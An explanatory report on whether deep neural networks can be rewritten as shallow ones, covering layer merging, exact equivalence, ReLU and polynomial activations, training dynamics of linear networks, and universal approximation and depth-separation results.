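# Can a deep neural network be rewritten as a shallow one? Nonlinear activations, exact conversion and depth separation

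## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The network calculates its output in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. A network with many layers is called deep.

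Deep networks dominate current practice, but whether a shallow network could do the same job is a separate, mathematical question. The answer depends on what counts as a layer, when two networks count as the same, and how large the shallow network can be.

### One network, worked by hand

A neural network is built from units, or neurons. In Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed function (the activation) to the total. Units that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Their weights form a matrix W with one row per unit, and their biases form a vector b, so before the activation, the layer maps its input vector x to Wx + b. This is called an affine map.

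A hidden layer is an affine map followed by an activation, which acts on each coordinate separately. The output is the result of applying one more affine map, without an activation, after the last hidden layer. "Hidden" means only "not an input or an output", as explained in LibreTexts' *The architecture of neural networks*. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its results to the next, and no layer sends results back to an earlier one.

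*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists several common activations, including the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The exact results on depth mostly concern ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, t), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and two outputs. The affine map of the hidden layer produces

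z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.

ReLU turns these into h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂), and the final affine map gives

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2.

For the input (0, 1), z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is (3, −6). For the input (1, 0), z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 2. ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, and the output is (0, −2).

Substituting one line into the next gives y₁ = 3 − 5x₁ for the first output where both units are on (z₁ and z₂ both positive). Where z₁ is negative and only the second unit is on, it gives y₁ = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂. The two formulas agree along the line z₁ = 0, so the graph of the output has a crease there but no jump. Such a function is called piecewise linear, which means that it is continuous and is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided (polyhedral) pieces of its domain. Every ReLU network computes a piecewise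 linear function, whatever its number of layers. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) restates the converse, that every piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that computes it exactly.

The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. For y₁ the constant is 5, the slope of the steepest piece, where both units are on. This number means little without the size of the region the inputs cover. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, notes that stretching the inputs by a factor a divides the Lipschitz constant by a, and that the stretched function needs a network of the same shape, with its first-layer weights divided by a. A theorem about a function with an extreme slope can therefore be restated with a gentle slope on an enormous domain, or the reverse.

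The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the width of a network is the width of its widest hidden layer. The size of a network is its total number of hidden units. The example has width 2 and size 2. Petersen and Zech instead use "size" for the number of adjustable weights and biases, which is 12 in the example, so size bounds from different authors may not be directly comparable.

### Counting layers

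Authors do not agree on how many layers the example has. Reed and Marks (1999), in *MLP Representational Capabilities*, note that some people call a network with one hidden layer a three-layer network, counting inputs, hidden units and outputs, while others call it a two-layer network because the inputs compute nothing. Usage still varies. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers and call the same network 1-layer, while Zhao calls it depth-two. A network with two hidden layers is a "four-layer network" in LibreTexts, has depth 3 in Safran, and has two layers in the title of Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues' *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (2026).

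In August 2026 Safran listed as open whether networks of depth 3 can represent every piecewise linear function. In October Brunck and colleagues proved that networks with two hidden layers can. "Depth 3" here means two hidden layers, so the proof answers Safran's question, but a reader who took it to mean three hidden layers would miss the connection.

In this report, depth means the number of hidden layers, which Reed and Marks recommend stating directly. In Safran's convention, a network of "depth k" has k − 1 hidden layers. Petersen and Zech use "shallow" only for networks with a single hidden layer. The title question is also worth asking for two, because the answer differs between one and two hidden layers.

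### When two networks count as the same

Eleftheriadis and colleagues call two networks strictly equivalent if they give the same output for every input in their domain. Two networks can therefore be strictly equivalent even if they have different numbers of layers or no weights in common.

Much then depends on the domain over which the two networks must be equal. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) requires equality at every point of the input space. Equality on a bounded domain is easier to achieve, as the small network above shows. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then z₂ is at least 1 and the second unit never switches off. Removing its ReLU, so that h₂ = z₂, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged at every point of that square. But at (−2, 0), outside the square, the original network outputs (12, −3) and the altered one outputs (13, −1).

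One can also require the two outputs to be close rather than equal. The stricter version sets a tolerance ε and requires the outputs to differ by no more than ε at every point of a domain. The looser version averages the error over a probability distribution of inputs; Safran uses the average squared difference. Suppose two functions take one input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their difference is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and base 0.003. The average squared error is only 0.001, but the functions differ by 1 at the tip of the spike. Zhao makes the general point that a good approximation on average may behave badly where inputs almost never fall.

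*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), which comes from work on compressing networks to fit small devices, offers a compromise by requiring the error to stay within ε on at least a stated share of the domain. Its example is a pair of hypothetical compressed networks, one exceeding ε on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. Both fail the every-point test, even though the difference would matter to anyone choosing between them.

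Unlike equality, closeness to within a fixed ε is not transitive. If f is within ε of g, and g is within ε of h, then f and h may be almost 2ε apart. More important for the title question, closeness is much easier to achieve than equality. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* treats exactness as essential to the problem because a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can already approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes on a closed and bounded region.

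The weakest sense of "the same function" in use is agreement on test data, a finite list of examples held back from training. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 networks trained on a problem in number theory. On average, two of these networks agreed on 99.2% of test predictions, and the paper concludes that they are "effectively computing the same function". In the strict sense they are not, because a typical pair differs on about one test input in 125, though the description may be fair for the paper's purposes. The figure also doesn't measure agreement on inputs unlike those in the test set.

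Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee even this much agreement. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models trained on the same data can give very different values on a typical test example. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that medical diagnosis models of about equal quality can disagree about the same patient. The disagreements cluster in particular cases, so an overall score doesn't show them.

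Still, a user may not need two networks to be equal at every input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers replacing one image classifier with a smaller one and notes that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, so their labels don't matter. It proposes a more practical requirement, that the two classifiers agree on a finite set of real images and on brighter or darker versions of them. One may also compare only the winning label. In an example from Eleftheriadis and colleagues, one classifier gives three classes the scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and another gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, so both choose the second class.

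How much a theorem proves depends on which sense it uses. A method for constructing a shallow network is strongest if the result equals the deep network on every input, whereas a proof that no small shallow network can replace the deep one is strongest if it rules out even closeness on average. If the proof rules out only exact equality, a small shallow network might still approximate the deep one very well.

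### Merging, existence and size

"Can a deep network be rewritten as a shallow one?" combines three questions. The first is whether the layers can be merged by one particular operation, multiplying their weight matrices. The second is whether any shallow network computes the same function, however its weights are obtained. The third is how large that shallow network must be, since one with more units than any computer can hold could not be built in practice.

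Multiplying the weight matrices together no longer works when an activation such as ReLU stands between them. An exact shallow equivalent still exists, because Brunck and colleagues proved that every ReLU network equals, at every input, some network with two hidden layers. However, some functions that a deeper network computes at modest size require exponentially many units in any shallower network.

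"Exponentially" is used here in its technical sense. Let d be the number of inputs. A quantity grows polynomially if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d² or d⁴. It grows exponentially if each additional input multiplies it by a fixed factor. For example, 2ᵈ doubles each time d increases by one.

| Inputs d | d² | d⁴ | 2ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
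| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At d = 50, storing one byte for each of 2ᵈ units would take more than a petabyte of memory. At d = 100, no conceivable machine could store them, while a layer of d² units would still be ordinary. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. In the top row, however, where d = 10, 2ᵈ is smaller than d⁴. The two are equal at d = 16, where both are 65,536, and 2ᵈ is larger from then on. A theorem about exponential growth describes what happens as d increases, so on its own it may not show that a network with a dozen inputs would need an impractical number of units.

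Upper and lower bounds on network size are also easy to confuse. A construction gives an upper bound on the number of units needed, and an impossibility proof gives a lower bound. For the function that returns the largest of N numbers, Zimmermann gives an upper bound by building a network with two hidden layers whose second layer has at most 2 to a power of order N log N units, which is more than exponential in N. The lower bound that Safran cites for the same function and number of layers is only quadratic in N. A far smaller network than Zimmermann's may therefore exist, but nobody has yet found one or ruled it out.

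## Why linear layers merge into one matrix and what an activation changes

Take a network with one hidden layer and delete its activation. The first affine map sends x to W₁x + b₁, and the second turns this into

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is a single affine map, with matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂, that gives the same output as the two separate steps for every x. A third affine map merges with it in the same way, giving the matrix W₃W₂W₁ and the bias W₃W₂b₁ + W₃b₂ + b₃, and the same is true for any number of layers. A network whose activation returns its input unchanged is called a linear network, and it can always be rewritten with no hidden layers.

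The widths of the hidden layers still matter because they limit which matrices the product can be. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The output of a hidden layer with r units varies in at most r independent directions, and later matrices cannot add more. The rank of the product is therefore at most the width of the narrowest layer. A layer of width r imposes no other restriction, because every matrix of rank r is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows.

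Merging can also make a network larger. A linear network with 1,000 inputs, a hidden layer of 10 units and 1,000 outputs has 20,000 weights in its two matrices, but the merged matrix has 1 million.

### Convolutions and skip connections

Image-recognition networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which each output depends on a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels, and every patch uses the same weights. The matrix for a convolution has many zeros and repeated entries, but the layer is still an affine map and merges like any other. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also merges if there is no activation, because x + Wx equals (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix.

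*RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts this to practical use. During training, each block of the network sends its input through three parallel branches (a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection) and adds the results. Each branch includes batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. These four numbers are fixed after training, so the normalisation amounts to multiplying the convolution's weights by γ/σ and adding a bias of β − μγ/σ. A 1×1 convolution is a 3×3 convolution with zeros around its central weight, and a skip connection is a 1×1 convolution whose matrix is the identity. The three branches therefore add up to one 3×3 convolution, provided they move across the image in equal steps and their padding at the borders matches.

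The merged network gives the same outputs as the three-branch one and is simpler to run. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best version classified over 80% of images correctly. On the same graphics card, RepVGG models ran 83% faster than ResNet-50, a widely used network with skip connections, and were more accurate. The conversion simplifies each layer but keeps the ReLU after every block, so the number of hidden layers stays the same.

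Consecutive convolutions can also merge. *RepNAS* (2021) lists a 1×1 convolution followed by a larger one among the standard cases. *RepSR* (2022) points out that merging can change the output at the image borders. The original network normally pads the second convolution's input with zeros. The merged version pads before the first convolution, which turns each zero into its bias b₁. The outputs therefore differ at the borders unless the original network pads with b₁ instead.

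### A ReLU between two matrices

Let W₁ have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let W₂ have rows (1, −1) and (2, 0), with no biases. Their product W₂W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (2, 4). Without an activation, the input x = (1, −1) gives (0, −2), and −x = (−1, 1) gives (0, 2), because any matrix maps opposite inputs to opposite outputs.

With a ReLU between the matrices, x = (1, −1) gives W₁x = (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the output is (0, 0). For −x, W₁(−x) = (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is (0, 2). No single matrix can produce both outputs, because a matrix that sends x to (0, 0) must also send −x to (0, 0). Adding a bias doesn't help, because an affine map sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. The midpoint of x and −x is the zero vector, so an affine map would have to send it to (0, 1), but the network outputs (0, 0).

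This proves that the network with its ReLU is not an affine map, so no network without hidden layers equals it. The proof does not rule out replacing two hidden layers with one, or twenty with two, because the replacements would have their own ReLUs and their weights need not be products of the original ones.

A small example shows the difference. Let the first hidden layer compute h = max(0, x) from a single number x, and let the second compute max(0, 1 − h). The output is 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both ReLUs switch on and off, so multiplying weights across them would change the function. Yet

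1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

is the same function at every x, and it needs only one hidden layer of two units. Its second unit has a bias of −1, which appears nowhere in the original network. Finding a shallow equal here meant looking at the function and building it afresh.

### Units that never switch

Some ReLUs don't prevent the matrices from merging. In the small network worked by hand earlier, one unit never switched off while both inputs lay between 0 and 1, so its ReLU could be removed. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) call such a unit stably active in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. A unit whose total is never positive is stably inactive. It always outputs zero, so the whole unit can be removed.

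In the first hidden layer, this depends on restricting the inputs, because a unit with any non-zero weight is on for some inputs and off for others if the inputs range over the whole space. Later layers receive the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative, so a unit there with no negative weights and no negative bias is on for every input to the network.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shows that K + 1 units can replace any number of always-on units that take non-negative inputs g and feed K outputs. Apart from a constant, the original units' joint effect on the outputs is to multiply g by a matrix M. Some vector s of non-negative numbers is large enough that adding it to each row of M leaves no negative entries. One unit can then compute s·g, and K others can compute (M_r + s)·g, one for each row M_r. None of these totals is ever negative,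 and subtracting the first from each of the others gives M_r·g exactly.

A whole hidden layer can be removed this way only if each of its units is either always on or always off. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this folding the layer, which joins the layers before and after it directly.

Serra and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For each unit, an optimisation program can find the largest and smallest total that any permitted input produces. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the permitted inputs were all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, including meaningless ones. Showing that a unit switches takes one input that turns it on and one that turns it off, but showing that it never switches means ruling out every input. Their search handles all the units together, but they still had to stop at networks with five hidden layers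 of 100 units or two of 800, because most runs were by then taking more than three hours.

With ordinary training, the method could remove almost nothing. When training included a penalty on large weights (ℓ₁ regularisation), set so as not to reduce accuracy, the method could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections in the larger MNIST networks without changing any output. No whole layer became stable, so the method made these networks narrower without reducing their depth.

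A looser test, which checks units only on the training images, finds more candidates. About 32% of units in the MNIST classifiers seemed never to switch, as did about 41% in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only around 1% of these units switched on the test images. Removing all the candidates gives an approximation of the original network, which may be good enough. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) took units that were almost always on or almost always off and adjusted their biases until they never switched. They also merged units that behaved alike. In a chemical-engineering design problem that used three such networks, these changes cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

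### Polynomial activations

For ReLU, then, the failure of merging leaves open whether a shallow equal exists. For some other activations a short argument rules one out.

Suppose that each unit squares its total. One hidden layer followed by an affine map then computes a weighted sum of squares of affine functions, which is a polynomial of degree at most 2. A second hidden layer squares such polynomials and reaches degree 4, and L hidden layers reach degree 2ᴸ. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, state the general rule, which is that the degrees of the activations multiply from layer to layer. (Their "L-layer" network has L − 1 hidden layers.)

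Widening a single hidden layer of squaring units adds more terms of degree 2 but never raises the degree. Two hidden layers with one squaring unit each can compute x⁴, but one hidden layer can't, however wide it is. Between −1 and 1, the best approximation to x⁴ by a polynomial of degree 2 is x² − 1/8, which is wrong by 1/8 at its worst points, so adding units can't bring the maximum error below that.

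Squaring units can also multiply, since x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. Four units in the first hidden layer are therefore enough to compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and two units in the second can multiply these to give x₁x₂x₃x₄. This product has degree 4, so again one hidden layer of squaring units can't compute it.

These results depend on keeping the same activation. A single unit that raises its total to the fourth power computes x⁴. More generally, one wide enough hidden layer of units that raise their totals to the power 2ᴸ can compute every polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. That layer may have to be very wide. For 10 inputs and degree 8, which three hidden layers of squaring units can reach, counting the possible terms shows that 43,758 units are always enough. ReLU offers another way around these limits, because the approximation by one wide hidden layer mentioned earlier works with any continuous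 activation that is not a polynomial. *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality* (Peyré, 2026) describes this condition as sharp.

A network can't always produce every polynomial that its degree allows. In a network with three inputs and two squaring units, each output is a combination of two squares, so the network can't produce x₁² + x₂² + x₃², even though that polynomial has degree 2. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposes a finer measure, the dimension of the set of polynomials that a network of given widths can produce.

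Polynomial activations are also awkward to use. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a trade-off in which low degrees restrict what the network can compute and high degrees often make the calculation numerically unstable. Even with squaring, seven applications in a row turn 2 into 2¹²⁸, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that many networks use.

### The same function can train differently

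Extra layers don't expand what a linear network can compute, but the network can still train differently from its merged matrix. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a linear network, it changes the individual layers' matrices, and the effect of changing one on their product depends on the size of the others.

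Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent components, each with a strength s that the network has to match. Let u be the strength that a network of N matrices has reached so far. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, the starting weights are suitably aligned and the steps are small, then u grows at a rate proportional to

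N u^(2 − 2/N) (s − u).

For a single matrix, N = 1 and the rate is s − u, so growth is fastest at the start and slows as u approaches its target. For N = 2, a linear network with one hidden layer, the rate is 2u(s − u). This is almost zero while u is small, so training plateaus for a long time and then suddenly improves.

With a hidden layer, the stronger components are also learned first. Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from u = 0.001. A single matrix brings each halfway to its target after about 0.69 units of time. With one hidden layer, the stronger component gets halfway at 1.04, when the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its target. The weaker one gets halfway only at 3.45. If the hidden layer has r units, training eventually picks up only the r strongest components, which gives the closest matrix of rank at most r.

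The calculation starts from special weights, but its curves were close to those from simulations with small random starting weights. In one task, they were also close to the curves of a nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. They also expected extra depth to slow training by only a limited amount if the starting weights were well chosen. Results from linear networks with 1 to 98 hidden layers, trained on MNIST, matched this expectation when training time was measured in steps, but each step takes longer in a deeper network.

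Depth can even speed up training. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) showed that training a linear network from small weights changes the merged matrix in the same way as gradient descent with altered steps. If the network has one output, the steps grow as the merged weights move away from zero, and the part of each step along the direction already travelled is multiplied by N, the number of layers. The formula for these steps doesn't include the widths of the hidden layers, and in experiments a hidden layer with one unit had about the same effect as one with 100.

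The effect of extra linear layers on training speed depends on the error being minimised. On a set of 2,565 gas-sensor measurements, with the step size tuned separately for each network, one or two extra linear layers made training slightly slower when the error was squared and much faster when it was raised to the fourth power. The first result agrees with Saxe and colleagues, who studied only squared error. When the weights started near zero, a linear network with three hidden layers made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and one with seven seemed stuck after 100,000. Starting each matrix near the identity removed the delay.

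The method also works in networks with ReLUs. Arora and colleagues replaced each fully connected matrix in a small MNIST network with two matrices in a row, which increased the number of parameters by about 15% and made training considerably faster. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents this as a practical technique. Because there is no activation between the two matrices, they can be multiplied into one after training without changing the network's output.

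In these examples, depth mainly changed how training reached a solution. When several solutions fit the data, depth can also change which one training reaches. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to recover a 100-by-100 low-rank matrix from a random selection of its entries. Many matrices fit the known entries, and a linear network of any depth with hidden layers of width 100 can represent all of them. When few entries were known, networks that multiplied three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than networks that multiplied two.

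The reason is the exponent 2 − 2/N, which also helps determine how fast the components of the product grow in their analysis. If one component is ten times larger than another, this factor makes it grow 10 times faster when N = 2, about 22 times faster when N = 3 and about 32 times faster when N = 4. Deeper products therefore build up a few strong components while the rest stay near zero, which suits a target of low rank but could do harm when the target has high rank.

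Linear networks remain a test case for theories of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list them among a growing number of settings that researchers can solve exactly. They report that, across many analyses, some components are learned well before others, and that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier training steps and penalties on large weights all strengthen this pattern. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) gives explicit solutions for training that starts from ordinary random weights rather than specially chosen ones. These solutions hold in certain limits, for a family of models that includes linear networks with one hidden layer. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses how the hidden layers change at the very start of training.

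### When rounding acts as an activation

Merging linear layers preserves the network's outputs in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can change them, usually by a tiny amount. In *Weight-Space Programming*, replacing always-on units is mathematically exact, but rounding shifts the computed scores by about 0.00003.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an experiment that made the effect of rounding significant. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision, here called m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything smaller in magnitude with zero, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two terms first gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes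 zero, so the total is 2.5m. Near zero, the rounding acts like an activation that sets small values to zero.

The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units with no activation, and 10 outputs, one for each digit in MNIST. The code divided the values in the first hidden layer by 2¹²⁵ to bring them into the range where this rounding occurs, then scaled the output back up at the end. Trained with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, the network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images. Backpropagation treats the layers as exactly linear, so it can't make use of the rounding. OpenAI then trained the network with evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient by trying random changes to the weights and comparing the results. This method can make use of the rounding because it runs the network as the computer calculates it, and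 accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. Multiplying that network's three weight matrices together would give a matrix that is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but it wouldn't compute the same function as the network that scored 96.7%.

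## What a single hidden layer can approximate and what it cannot equal

With a nonlinear activation, even one hidden layer can approximate a very wide range of functions, a result known as the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for inputs between 0 and 1 and any continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. For every continuous function f of such inputs and every tolerance ε, some network with one hidden layer is within ε of f at every point. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar theorem in the same year.

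Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then proved, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, that any activation works unless it is a polynomial. Apart from some very irregular cases, this holds even for activations with jumps.

The units also need biases. Without them, units that compute sin(t) can only produce functions with f(−x) = −f(x), so they can't approximate cos(x). A ReLU network with no biases outputs 0 at the origin, as Peyré points out, so it can't approximate even the constant 1 there.

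Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and doesn't construct a network. It assumes that there is some continuous function that networks with one hidden layer can't approximate arbitrarily closely. A standard theorem of analysis then gives a nonzero weighting of the points of the domain, with positive and negative weights, under which the output of every possible hidden unit averages to zero. Cybenko showed that only the all-zero weighting does this, so the assumption is false.

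### Building an approximation from ReLUs

With ReLUs and one input, building the network is easy. Take f(t) = t² between 0 and 1, mark the points of its graph at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and join them with straight lines. The four lines have slopes 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. A unit that computes max(0, t − c) has no effect until t reaches c and adds a constant slope from then on, so the chain of lines is exactly

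0.25 max(0, t) + 0.5 max(0, t − 0.25) + 0.5 max(0, t − 0.5) + 0.5 max(0, t − 0.75).

This four-unit network has an error of at most 1/64 between 0 and 1. With m units the largest error is 1/(4m²), so doubling the width divides it by four. The same method works for any continuous function on an interval, if the marks are close enough together that the function barely changes between them.

The approximation fails outside the interval. The network's output continues at its last slope, so at t = 10 it is 16.75 instead of 100. Adding units doesn't fix this, because a ReLU network with one input has finitely many bends and is straight beyond the last one, while the slope of t² keeps increasing. The theorem therefore needs a bounded domain.

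With several inputs, each unit still receives only one weighted sum of them, so the construction above handles any function of a single weighted sum, called a ridge function. Leshno and colleagues complete the argument with the known result that sums of ridge functions can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. For example, the earlier formula for the product x₁x₂ combines two ridge functions, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Replacing each square with ten connected line segments gives a network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, whose output is within 0.0025 of the product everywhere on the unit square.

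Peyré's general proof uses exponentials of weighted sums instead of squares. Multiplying two of these exponentials gives another one, so, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, sums of them can approximate any continuous function. The proof then replaces each exponential with a chain of straight line segments.

### How many units it takes

The theorem puts no limit on the width or the size of the weights, and Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights, and Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning.

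Later work measured how the error falls as the width n grows. For functions of d inputs with smoothness s (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLUᵏ Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (Mao, Siegel and Xu, 2024) showed that one hidden layer of ReLUs reaches an error of order n^(−s/d), for s up to (d + 3)/2. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/s) units, which grows exponentially with d if s is fixed.

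Choosing better weights doesn't avoid this. Maiorov and Meir, in *On the near optimality of the stochastic approximation of smooth functions*, cite a lower bound on the error of order n^(−s/(d−1)), which shrinks almost as slowly. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) confirms this "curse of dimensionality" for one hidden layer.

In 1993 Barron identified a class of functions that a single hidden layer of n units can approximate with an error that falls as C/√n, whatever the number of inputs. When a function is written as a mixture of waves, C is the sum of each wave's strength multiplied by its frequency, and the function belongs to the class if C is finite. Such a function is an average over a suitable probability distribution of units, so one can approximate it by drawing n units at random from that distribution and averaging them. The error shrinks as it does in an opinion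 poll, where accuracy depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

*Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (2020) proves the 1/√n rate for ReLUs at every point of a bounded domain. It includes a new proof because Barron's extension from threshold units to sigmoidal ones seemed to have a gap.

The table shows roughly how many units these rates give for an error of 0.1, with C and all other constants set to 1.

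| Inputs d | Smoothness 1 | Smoothness 2 | Barron's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 100 |

The number of units in the last column can still depend on d, because C can grow with d. It is proportional to C², so a function with C = 1,000 would need 100 million units.

### Gentle functions at a fixed accuracy

The lower bound cited by Maiorov and Meir describes the limit as the error shrinks towards zero, and it may not apply until the error is very small. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) instead held the accuracy fixed and let the number of inputs, d, grow. They considered functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, with inputs distributed uniformly over the cube where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and measured the root-mean-square error,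 ε. For any fixed ratio L/ε, a single hidden layer needs a width only polynomial in d.

Their proof also starts from waves. Each wave depends on a weighted sum K·x, where K is a vector of d integers whose Euclidean length sets the wave's frequency. High-frequency waves are steep, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant L can contain only small amounts of them. In the simplest case, where the function takes the same values on opposite faces of the cube, dropping every wave with K longer than k adds an error of at most L/(πk). If K has length at most k, it has at most k² non-zero entries, so the number of remaining waves grows no faster than d to the power k². Each is a ridge function, which ReLUs can approximate.

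For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the general bound on the width grows as d³⁴, though this is only an upper bound and the true requirement may be far lower. An error of 0.5 is also easier to achieve than it may seem. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can vary by as much as 2√d across the cube, but evenly spread inputs rarely produce values near the extremes. By Poincaré's inequality, approximating the function with a suitable constant, which requires no hidden units, already gives a root-mean-square error of at most 2/π, or about 0.64, for any number of inputs.

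Hsu and colleagues drew the weights and biases of the hidden layer at random and adjusted only the output weights. They also proved that, for such networks, the power of d must grow roughly as (L/ε)². One of their hard functions is a multiple of sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)), where ℓ is the number of inputs in the sum. This is a ridge function, so a network whose hidden weights can be chosen freely could use the one-input construction to approximate it with far fewer units.

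The polynomial bound is also for error averaged over evenly spread inputs, so it doesn't guarantee a small error at every point. Safran shows that under some other input distributions, functions with the same Lipschitz constant need exponentially many units.

### A function with three creases

A single hidden layer of ReLUs can exactly represent a piecewise linear function of one input, although Cybenko called exact representation "asking for too much". Such a function has finitely many bends, and one unit for each bend, plus two for the overall slope, is enough to reproduce it on the whole line.

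With two inputs this is no longer always possible. Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, proved that no network with one hidden layer of ReLUs equals max(0, x₁, x₂), however wide it is. This function is 0 where both inputs are negative and equals the larger input elsewhere. Its three flat pieces meet along three rays from the origin, which run left along the x₁ axis, down the x₂ axis, and up the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

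A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of units max(0, a·x + b), plus a constant. Each unit bends along the entire line a·x + b = 0, and its slope changes by the same amount everywhere on that line. If several units share a line, their changes add up and may cancel, but the total is still the same everywhere on the line. Units with other lines don't affect this total, because on this line they bend only where the two lines cross. So the network either has a crease along the entire line or has none.

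The function has a crease at (1, 1), where it equals x₁ on one side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and x₂ on the other, but no crease at (−1, −1), where it is 0 on both sides. (If another unit's line passes through one of these points, a nearby point on the diagonal works too.) No network with one hidden layer can have a crease on only half of a line, so none equals max(0, x₁, x₂).

The argument also works with points close to the origin, so no such network equals the function even on a small square around the origin. The universal approximation theorem still guarantees a network within ε of the function on that square for any ε above zero, so approximation to any accuracy does not imply equality.

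A second hidden layer removes the obstacle, because

max(0, x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁)).

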